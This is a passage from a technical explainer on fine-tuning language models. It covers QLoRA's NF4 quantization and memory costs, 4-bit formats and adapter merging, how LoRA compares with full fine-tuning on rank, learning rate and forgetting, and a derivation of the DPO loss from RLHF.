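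NF4 aims to use all 16 codes about equally often. If *Q*(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies, the formula for the levels of a *k*-bit code is

*q*ᵢ = ½ · [*Q*(*i*/(2^*k* + 1)) + *Q*((*i* + 1)/(2^*k* + 1))]

followed by rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. The outermost values of *Q* are infinite, so a real program has to cut them off a little further in. The formula also gives no level at exactly zero, which is useful for entries such as padding. The researchers therefore computed 8 levels for the negative half and 9 for the positive half, each including a zero, and dropped the duplicate.

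"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" tested whether the weights of each unit in LLaMA 7B follow a bell curve. At a 5% significance threshold, 7.5% of the units failed, when about 5% would fail by chance. NF4 is designed to use its codes equally often, which doesn't necessarily minimize rounding errors, so it also needed a test on real models. Across models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, mean perplexity was 27.4 with NF4, 29.5 with the better of two 4-bit floating-point formats and 34.3 with 4-bit integers.

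**Double quantization.** A 32-bit *c* for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. QLoRA compresses these constants as well. It takes them in groups of 256, subtracts their mean, stores each in 8 bits and keeps one 32-bit constant for the group. The overhead falls to

8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) ≈ 0.127 bits per weight

This saves about 0.4 GB on a model with 8 billion weights and 3 GB on one with 65 billion.

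**Paged optimizers** keep a run from crashing when a batch with an unusually long text briefly needs more memory than the GPU has. They move Adam's running averages to the computer's main memory when space runs out and bring them back when the next update needs them. Dettmers and colleagues found no slowdown on a 65-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 16, but they didn't measure how much the transfers slow training when they occur. For a small adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages take up well under 1 GB, so moving them frees little memory.

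**Training through frozen weights.** The 4-bit codes are only for storage. Whenever a layer runs, the program converts its weights back to 16 bits and computes

*y* = dequant(*W*)*x* + (α/*r*)*BAx*

In the backward pass, QLoRA converts the rounded weights again to carry the gradient to earlier layers. The weights were rounded once, before training, so the gradient passes through a fixed matrix of ordinary numbers, as in LoRA, rather than through a rounding step. Training updates only *A* and *B*, which stay in 16 bits. Because *B* starts at zero, training starts from the rounded model, which is slightly worse than the original. The adapter can make up for some of the rounding errors as it learns the task.

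This conversion slows training. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) timed five models of up to 7 billion parameters on an older data-centre GPU and found that 16-bit LoRA trained 17% to 42% faster than QLoRA. Keeping a fifth of the layers in 16 bits made QLoRA about 5% faster at the same accuracy. Also restricting the adapters to the later layers, so that the backward pass could stop early, raised the gain to 11% but lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points. If the 16-bit model fits on the GPU, plain LoRA is the better choice.

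### The memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

The table below compares the three methods for a model with exactly 8 billion weights. The figures are for rank-16 adapters with 44 million weights, 16-bit gradients, and 32-bit numbers for Adam's averages and the extra copy of each trained weight. A GB here is a billion bytes.

| Memory in GB | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0 | 16 | 4.13 |
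| Trained weights, 16-bit | 16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gradients | 16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 32-bit copy of trained weights | 32 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Adam's two averages | 64 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total | 128 | 16.7 | 4.8 |

The QLoRA figure for frozen weights is 8 billion × 4.127 bits. In practice it is higher, because programs usually use 16 bits per weight for the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. In Llama-3.1-8B these tables hold about a billion weights, so this adds roughly 1.6 GB.

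The memory needed for full fine-tuning depends heavily on the number formats. LLaMA Factory, a popular open-source training program, gives a rule of thumb of 18 bytes per weight, or 8 if everything is in 16 bits. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 144 or 64 GB. A presentation by Dettmers and colleagues lists 84 GB for full fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, or 12 bytes per weight, and 5 GB for QLoRA.

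None of these totals includes activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps for the backward pass. For LLaMA 7B and a single text of 512 tokens, Dettmers and colleagues estimated that the intermediate values outside attention take 567 MB, over 20 times as much as the adapter's own weights. Gradient checkpointing, which discards most of these values and recomputes them when needed, reduced this to 18 MB. The amount grows with the number of tokens in a batch, so eight texts of 2,048 tokens would need 32 times as much, or about 18 GB without checkpointing and 0.6 GB with it. Recomputing adds roughly one forward pass to both full fine-tuning and LoRA, so LoRA's saving in arithmetic shrinks from a third to about a quarter.

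The model also computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position. In Islam's tests, Llama-3.2-3B needed 3.8 GiB more memory beyond its weights than Phi-3-mini did, mostly because its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

These extras explain why QLoRA saves less in practice than the table suggests. Using small batches of short texts on Qwen2.5-7B, Islam measured peak memory use of 19.1 GiB for 16-bit LoRA and 10.0 GiB for QLoRA. The shop could just fit plain LoRA on a 24 GB card, though longer messages might force it to switch to QLoRA. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the 16-bit weights alone take up 27.5 GiB, while a complete QLoRA run peaked at 12.4 GiB.

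### Does 4-bit storage make the model worse?

In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues found no average loss in accuracy with NF4 compared with 16-bit LoRA. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on two datasets and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The average score was 53.0% with 16-bit LoRA, 53.1% with NF4 and 52.2% with an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format. Individual NF4 results ranged from 1.3 points below 16-bit LoRA to 1.4 points above it, so the test could easily miss a small loss in a particular model.

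More recent supervised fine-tuning experiments give similar results. On eight common-sense tests, Islam got 89.0% with 16-bit LoRA and 88.8% with QLoRA for Qwen2.5-7B. The gap was about 0.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tested a model with only 60 million parameters, where one might expect rounding to hurt more. Its accuracy at writing database queries was 53.4% with 16-bit LoRA and 53.2% with NF4, while peak memory fell from 1.59 to 0.60 GB. These tests have short answers, and small errors could build up more over long reasoning.

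Newer GPUs can multiply some 4-bit formats directly, whereas NF4 needs a lookup table to turn each code into a number. The main such formats are NVFP4, from NVIDIA, and MXFP4, an open standard. In both, each code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which brings it to about 4.5 bits per weight, while MXFP4 stores one for every 32 weights, which brings it to 4.25, and its scales can only be powers of two.

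The coarser scales make MXFP4 less accurate. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that NVFP4 was about as good as 4-bit integers and that MXFP4 was much worse. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports two corrections that shrink the average gap to NVFP4 from 10% to less than 1%. Converting a finished model to NVFP4 can lower its scores only slightly. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the conversion lowered scores across several tests by 0.6 points for a 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

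*QeRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA and several universities, compared the formats under reinforcement learning. They trained LoRA adapters on two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Format of the frozen weights | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 61.2 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 88.1 |
| NF4 | 57.5 | 76.1 | 70.5 | 85.0 |
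| MXFP4 | 59.8 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 86.4 |
| NVFP4 | 59.4 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 88.5 |

Quantization lowered scores by up to 5.8 points before training, and training recovered much of that loss. *QeRL* argues that 4-bit models consistently do better than 16-bit ones in this kind of training, because rounding errors make the model try more varied answers. The table supports this only for NVFP4. NF4 tied with 16-bit LoRA on the smaller model and scored 3.1 points lower on the larger one, and MXFP4 scored lower on both. NVFP4's advantage was 7.2 points on one model but only 0.4 on the other, so the result needs to be replicated. *QeRL* also says that such noise often harms supervised fine-tuning, where the aim is to imitate the examples.

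*What Broke & Why* (2026) found that NF4 and 16-bit adapters performed about equally after reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Both raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition by 2 to 5 points, but scores varied by 3 or 4 points between repeated runs, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference between the formats.

Some researchers now use 4-bit numbers for the training arithmetic as well as for storage. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B with the 4-bit format NVFP4 matched 16-bit training on AIME problems. Training in 4-bit arithmetic could eventually remove QLoRA's speed penalty, but it requires recent hardware.

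### Merging into a 4-bit model can erase the training

Many developers want a single 4-bit file after QLoRA training. The obvious method is to dequantize the base model, add *BA* and round the sum to 4 bits again, but this can undo most of the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained adapters to sort bank customers' questions by intent, then merged them this way into models that came in NVFP4 or MXFP4. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

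| Model | Format | Base model | Separate adapter | Merged and rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | NVFP4 | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | NVFP4 | 69.6 | 92.8 | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | MXFP4 | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MXFP4 | 60.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 |

In the earlier NF4 example, a dequantized weight of 0.027 sits exactly on a level, and the next level up is 0.441 × 0.08 = 0.035. If the adapter adds 0.001, the result is 0.028, which rounds back to 0.027 because that level is much closer. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* reports that adapter changes are typically about 0.001 and that only 18% of the adapter's effect on the model's output scores survived rounding.

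A more accurate rounding method doesn't necessarily help, because the best 4-bit approximation of "base model plus a tiny change" is usually the base model. Li and colleagues found this to be true of 99.4% of the 140,000 blocks they checked. The MXFP4 models lost far less, but they were much larger and came from other developers. A separate test suggested that the difference came from the rounding rule rather than the format. GPTQ, which uses sample data to choose the rounding, kept 94% of the gain on the Llama model.

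Other methods prepare for the merge during training. One rounds the sum of base weights and adapter in every forward pass, so that the adapter learns changes large enough to survive rounding. With this approach, Li and colleagues lost at most 0.2 points in the merge. Their own method trains only the block scales and leaves the 4-bit codes unchanged, so the merge is exact. Each training step on the Llama model also took 3.9 times less compute. QA-LoRA, which *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes, restricts the adapter so that it fits exactly into the offsets of an integer format. NVFP4 and MXFP4 have no such offsets, so QA-LoRA doesn't work with them.

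Training in 16 bits and quantizing afterwards loses less of the update. The original 16-bit weights lie at varying distances from the quantization levels, so even a small update pushes some of them across the midpoint between two levels, and part of the update survives. But the model still loses accuracy. *QATFactory* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning in 16 bits, and converting the result to NVFP4 cut its average on five maths tests from 52.1% to 48.1%. Training with the quantization already in place gave 50.8%.

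If the shop uses QLoRA, it is safest to keep the adapter separate from the 4-bit model, because that is the combination it trained. If it needs a single file and has the memory, it can add the adapter to the dequantized weights and save the result in 16 bits, which loses almost nothing but takes up 16 GB. Adding the adapter to the original 16-bit weights gives a file of the same size, but the adapter may then correct for rounding errors that those weights don't have. Whichever it chooses, the shop should run its test messages through the final model, because merging happens after training and any errors it introduces won't show up in the training loss.

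## Does LoRA learn as well as full fine-tuning, and with which settings?

LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning on the amount of data most projects have, if its rank is high enough and its learning rate is well chosen. The earliest comparisons hardly tested this, because they mostly used tasks that are easy for current models, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested programming and maths instead. They started from Llama-2-7B, which had only been pretrained. In some runs they continued pretraining, using next-token prediction on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages. In others they used SFT on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million tokens of maths problems and solutions. They searched for the best learning rate for each method,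 then tested the models on HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems, and GSM8K, which has school maths problems. The table gives the best scores in percent.

| Training | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | HumanEval | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Continued pretraining on maths | GSM8K | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| SFT on programming | HumanEval | 49.7 | 49.8 |
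| SFT on maths | GSM8K | 64.2 | 63.4 |

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to perform about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but for programming it did so only at rank 256. After four epochs, the programming score was 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. For maths, rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning, with a score of 62.4%.

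A small adapter may be unable to represent the weight changes full fine-tuning makes. In continued pretraining on code, accounting for 90% of the variance in Δ*W*, the weight change from full fine-tuning, required a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. Biderman and colleagues point out that a good low-rank solution could still exist, even if full fine-tuning doesn't normally find it.

Models trained with LoRA also lost less of their earlier abilities, which the researchers measured as the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7%. After 16 epochs of SFT on maths, the scores were 55.9% with full fine-tuning and 56.7% with LoRA.

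### How much can an adapter learn?

In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines Lab studied what rank an adapter needs for a given amount of data. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on Tulu3, a set of instructions and responses, and on part of OpenThoughts3, which contains long reasoning. They used ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each. For SFT they compared log loss rather than scores on written answers, so here LoRA "matches" full fine-tuning if both predict the example responses equally well after the same number of training steps.

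High-rank adapters followed almost the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first, then fell behind as their learning slowed. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened. On a model with 1 billion parameters, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, which may be random variation.

You can roughly check whether an adapter is big enough by comparing how many bits it can store with how many the training data contains. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and a typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token, judging by the loss. If the shop has 5,000 replies of 100 tokens each, they contain about 500,000 bits, while a rank-16 adapter with 44 million weights could hold about 88 million. In continued pretraining, the data can far exceed the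 adapter's capacity. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens, or about 20 billion bits, while a rank-256 adapter for that model has about 640 million weights and could hold about 1.3 billion bits.

Comparing an adapter's capacity in bits with the number of training tokens can overestimate how much the adapter will learn. A rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B should hold about 80 million bits, slightly more than the 73 million tokens of programming data, yet it scored 14 points below the best result of full fine-tuning. The estimate of 2 bits per weight comes from very long training on artificial data, and Thinking Machines Lab says it can't yet accurately predict when an adapter will run out of capacity.

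More recent results on written answers also show a gap at low rank. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) trained Llama 2-7B for one epoch with rank-8 adapters and with full fine-tuning, choosing the best learning rate for each. With Adam, the usual optimizer, LoRA scored 59.6% on maths and full fine-tuning scored 61.7%. On programming the scores were 27.9% and 35.6%, but on common-sense questions they were almost equal, at 67.4% and 67.5%. Programming seems to need the most capacity, perhaps because code differs most from the pretraining text.

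### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank 1 was enough in reinforcement learning (RL). In the policy-gradient method it used, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. Each answer then changes the weights in proportion to

advantage · ∇ log *p*(answer)

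In reinforcement learning, the gradient ∇ log *p* depends on the model's answer but not on whether that answer is right. Only the advantage reflects correctness, and with a right-or-wrong reward it provides about 1 bit of information per answer, regardless of length, whereas SFT on a 1,000-token response can provide about 1,000 bits.

In one experiment, the researchers trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, so the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the rewards. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, more than nine times as many. Within the noise of RL, this adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on two maths datasets. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace and did similarly on unseen problems from the AIME competition.

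Hugging Face followed the Thinking Machines Lab recipe with a different model, SmolLM3-3B, for 500 training steps. A rank-1 adapter had about the same average reward as full fine-tuning throughout the run. The comparison covers only rewards on the training problems, but it suggests that the original result doesn't depend on one training program.

The counting argument shows that an adapter has enough capacity, but not that training will find a good solution, so experiments are still needed. The argument also assumes a single reward per answer, so it doesn't cover on-policy distillation, where the teacher model gives feedback on every token.

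### Which layers, and what learning rate?

Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Adapting only the attention matrices, as was originally advised, works poorly. Thinking Machines Lab compared attention-only adapters at rank 256 with feed-forward-only adapters at rank 128. Both had about 0.25 billion weights, but the attention-only adapters did clearly worse. Adapting both types of matrix worked about as well as adapting the feed-forward matrices alone. Biderman and colleagues got similar results in programming, so adapting both types in every layer is a safe default.

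LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tried a range of rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated a ratio of 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the best ratio may be closer to 15, but the evidence is anecdotal. *B* starts at zero, so changes to *A* have little effect at first, and this slow phase takes up much of a short run.

Nobody has fully explained the factor of ten. One simple derivation predicts a ratio equal to the dimension of the model's token vectors divided by 2α, which would be 64 for an 8-billion-parameter model with α = 32. But the measured ratio stays near ten across models of different sizes.

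The reason the best rate hardly depends on the rank is better understood. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analysed a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. In the LoRA equation, the adapter adds (α/*r*)*BAx* to a layer's output:

1. *Ax* contains *r* numbers, each a sum over the *k* entries of the input. If every weight in *A* moves by η in a helpful direction, each of these numbers changes by roughly η*k*.
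2. Each output of *B* is a sum over those *r* numbers. If the weights in *B* also move by η, the output changes by roughly *r* · η · η*k* = η²*rk*.
3. Multiplying by α/*r* leaves αη²*k*, which doesn't depend on *r*.

With a constant multiplier instead of α/*r*, the change would be proportional to η²*r*, so quadrupling the rank would halve the best learning rate. With α/*r*, Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate still changed between rank 4 and rank 512, but by less than a factor of two. Chen and colleagues also found that the α/*r* version worked only in a narrow range of learning rates on a 1-billion-parameter model, and that training failed at rates slightly above the best one.

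When *A* started at zero and *B* at random values, with a multiplier of 1, however, the best learning rate was almost the same for every rank and for full fine-tuning. A team could therefore tune the learning rate on a small adapter, with less compute, before training the whole model.

Researchers disagree about how to set α. Thinking Machines Lab used 32 at every rank and couldn't find a better value. Biderman and colleagues recommend setting α to twice the rank, because at rank 256 an α of 512 did much better than 32 or 256 at every learning rate they tried. Both rules give an α of 32 at rank 16, so the shop can start with those settings.

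Large batches can hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's loss fell further behind that of full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. This is probably because the product *BA* is harder to train than *W* itself. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so using a batch of 16 or 32 examples should do little harm.

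### Preset and tuned learning rates

Even the factor-of-ten rule doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Their main test used an encoder, which reads a whole text and labels it instead of writing a reply. They fixed the learning rates in advance at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, and trained 15 models with each method.

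Full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe prompts), and LoRA averaged 82.6%. The gap was 2.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.17 to 2.95. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to call the methods equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 2 points of zero. The interval is entirely above zero, so full fine-tuning was ahead, but it includes values on both sides of 2, so the experiment didn't show whether the difference was small enough to ignore.

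They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset rate, so the ratio between their learning rates was still ten. Compared with these better rates, the preset rates had lowered the validation score by 3.4 points for LoRA and only 0.2 for full fine-tuning. In 15 new runs per method at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The interval for the difference (full fine-tuning minus LoRA) was now −0.75 to 0.00 points, which meets the standard for equivalence.

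The usual LoRA learning rate may have been too high partly because Alderete and colleagues multiplied *BA* by 16, whereas Biderman and colleagues multiplied it by 2. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in accuracy on one classification task with a small encoder. But on a decoder, the type of model that writes text, full fine-tuning led by 2.7 or 2.8 points at the preset learning rates, which the researchers didn't tune. The lead disappeared when they trained the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. LoRA gained 4.0 points from this, but nothing from a meaningless sentence of the same length.

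This is a good reason for the shop to train a few adapters instead of one. It could use rank 16, adapt every layer, and try learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁴. If the lowest or highest of these works best, the shop should try another learning rate beyond that end of the range. If none of the adapters writes good replies, a higher rank is worth testing next.

### Does LoRA really forget less?

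Two models can have the same accuracy even if their weights have changed in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined these changes with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

*W* = Σᵢ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

Each part measures how far the input points in direction *v*ᵢ and adds a matching amount of direction *u*ᵢ to the output. The singular value σᵢ is the part's strength. Full fine-tuning left the strongest directions nearly unchanged, but after LoRA, some of the strongest barely resembled any direction in the original matrix.

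The researchers call these new directions intruder dimensions. A direction counts as one if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below a chosen threshold. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In Llama-2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths had none. They also appeared in RoBERTa, a small older model, where LoRA and full fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy on all six tasks but produced different internal structures.

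To find out whether the intruder dimensions did any harm, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix and left everything else alone:

*W*_new = *W*_tuned + (λ − 1)σ*uv*ᵀ

λ scales the intruder dimension, so a value of 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 removes it. Forgetting here means the rise in loss on text like that used in pretraining. In a rank-256 model trained on maths, a λ of 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of LoRA's forgetting and contribute little to the new skill.

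LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of these tests. It forgot more at high learning rates and when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next task. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. The shop should therefore train separate adapters for returns and wholesale orders from the same base model, rather than merging one and training the other on top.

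Full fine-tuning can also forget less if it uses a lower learning rate. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the rates that taught the new task best. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) also compared models trained at other rates and models saved partway through training. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held for a small GPT-2 model on maths, programming and instructions, and for Llama-2-7B on maths.

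Liu and colleagues tested only maths at the 7-billion-parameter scale, and Biderman and colleagues had already found a slightly better trade-off with full fine-tuning for maths. LoRA had the clearer advantage in programming, and that comparison still needs repeating on a larger model with a range of learning rates.

The result also depends on using the same optimizer for fine-tuning as for pretraining. Most open models were pretrained with Adam or a close relative, but some recent ones, including Kimi K2, were pretrained with a newer optimizer called Muon. Qu and colleagues found that switching optimizers harms full fine-tuning more than LoRA. When they fine-tuned a Muon-pretrained model with Adam, LoRA reached slightly lower perplexity on new text than full fine-tuning.

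### Are the newer variants better?

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA. DoRA trains the length and direction of the weight vectors separately. PiSSA initializes *A* and *B* with the strongest singular directions of *W*, instead of random numbers and zeros, and freezes the rest of *W*. MiLoRA does the same with the weakest directions. Many of the papers report large gains over plain LoRA.

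Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 such papers and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, tuning the learning rate for each. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for Gemma-3-1B on maths at rank 128 and batch size 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5 | 20.7 |
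| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 13.3 | 9.6 |

A paper that tested only a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would report a 3-point gain for PiSSA, while one that tested only 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ would report a loss of more than 1 point. The two methods' best scores differ by 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

The methods need different learning rates because the loss curves more steeply around some starting points than others. For a simple loss of ½*cw*², where *c* is the curvature, the gradient is *cw*, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns *w* into (1 − η*c*)*w*. If η is greater than 2/*c*, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and training diverges. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that the curvature at PiSSA's starting point was about ten times that at LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower.

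With tuned learning rates, all ten methods scored within 0.84 points of each other on that model. LoRA and four variants differed by at most 1.81 points on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A variant can still help in particular cases. For example, DoRA scored about a point higher than LoRA on Gemma at rank 8. These comparisons measured accuracy on the new task, and methods with similar accuracy could still differ in how much the model forgets.

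Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*, claim a more consistent advantage. If *G* is the gradient of the loss for the full matrix *W*, full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent changes *W* by −η*G*. When LoRA updates only *B*, with a multiplier of 1, it changes *W* by −η*GA*ᵀ*A*, which can have a quite different size and direction. LoFT corrects the step to

−η*GA*ᵀ(*AA*ᵀ)⁻¹*A*

This is the closest step to −η*G* that the current *A* allows. LoFT updates *A* and *B* in turn and adjusts Adam's running averages to match each change. At full rank, it is identical to full fine-tuning with AdamW, a common version of Adam. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight common-sense tests at rank 16.

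| Model | LoRA | DoRA | LoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 73.6 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 68.7 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.6 |

LoFT's 12-point gain over LoRA on LLaMA2-7B seems to come from a failed LoRA run, since LoRA scored 50.1% on that model's yes-or-no questions, about the same as guessing. On the newest model, LoFT's lead is under a point. Lee and colleagues found no such advantage with tuned learning rates, but they tested LoFT only on small models, so its results on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models still need an independent check. LoFT also used up to 26% more memory than LoRA. The shop would probably gain more by spending the same effort on trying another learning rate for plain LoRA.

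## How does direct preference optimization work?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen response in each preference pair more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures the change in each response's probability against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The loss is a one-line formula derived from an older, more complicated method, and the derivation shows what DPO assumes.

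The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compare pairs of responses from a model that has already gone through SFT, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that earn high rewards. The usual algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), keeps several models in memory, generates new responses throughout training and can be unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed how to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

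### Deriving the loss

**From preferences to rewards.** RLHF and DPO both usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% probability. To train a reward model, developers minimize −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where *y*⁺ is the chosen response and *y*⁻ is the rejected one.

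The formula assumes that one number per response can explain everybody's choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list two ways this assumption fails. People's preferences can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and different people want different things. If half the online shop's staff like short replies and the other half like warm ones, the formula can only score the two kinds of reply as equal.

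**The objective.** RLHF looks for the model *p*_θ that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(*p*_θ ‖ *p*_ref)

Here *p*_ref is the reference model, and the average is over responses generated by *p*_θ. The KL divergence is the average of log[*p*_θ(*y*|*x*)/*p*_ref(*y*|*x*)] over the same responses, so it grows as the model moves away from the reference. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. It also keeps the model from producing only a single high-scoring response.

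**The best possible model.** This objective has an exact solution:

*p*\*(*y*|*x*) = *p*_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) = Σ_y *p*_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

*Z*(*x*), called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why *p*\* is the best model, take the logarithm of the first equation and solve for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[*p*\*(*y*|*x*)/*p*_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

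Substituting this into the objective for one prompt gives β log *Z*(*x*) − β · KL(*p*_θ ‖ *p*\*). Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the objective is highest when *p*_θ = *p*\*. This assumes that the network can represent *p*\* and that the reference model gives every relevant response a probability above zero.

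Suppose the reference model can write only two drafts, a kind one with probability 0.2 and a curt one with probability 0.8, and the kind draft has a reward of 1 and the curt one a reward of 0. The best model writes the kind draft 40% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 0.5 and 99.98% if β is 0.1.

A real model can write far more than two drafts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses, too many to compute *Z*(*x*) by summing over them all. This makes the exact solution hard to use directly.

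**The partition function cancels.** The equation for the reward contains the term β log *Z*(*x*), which is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so this term drops out. Rafailov and colleagues then replaced the unknown *p*\* with the model in training, which gives the DPO loss for one pair:

*L* = −log σ(β log[*p*_θ(*y*⁺|*x*)/*p*_ref(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log[*p*_θ(*y*⁻|*x*)/*p*_ref(*y*⁻|*x*)])

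This is the log loss for predicting which response the person chose, where each response's reward is β times its log ratio. Leaving out *Z*(*x*) changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model, because it shifts every response's reward by the same amount.

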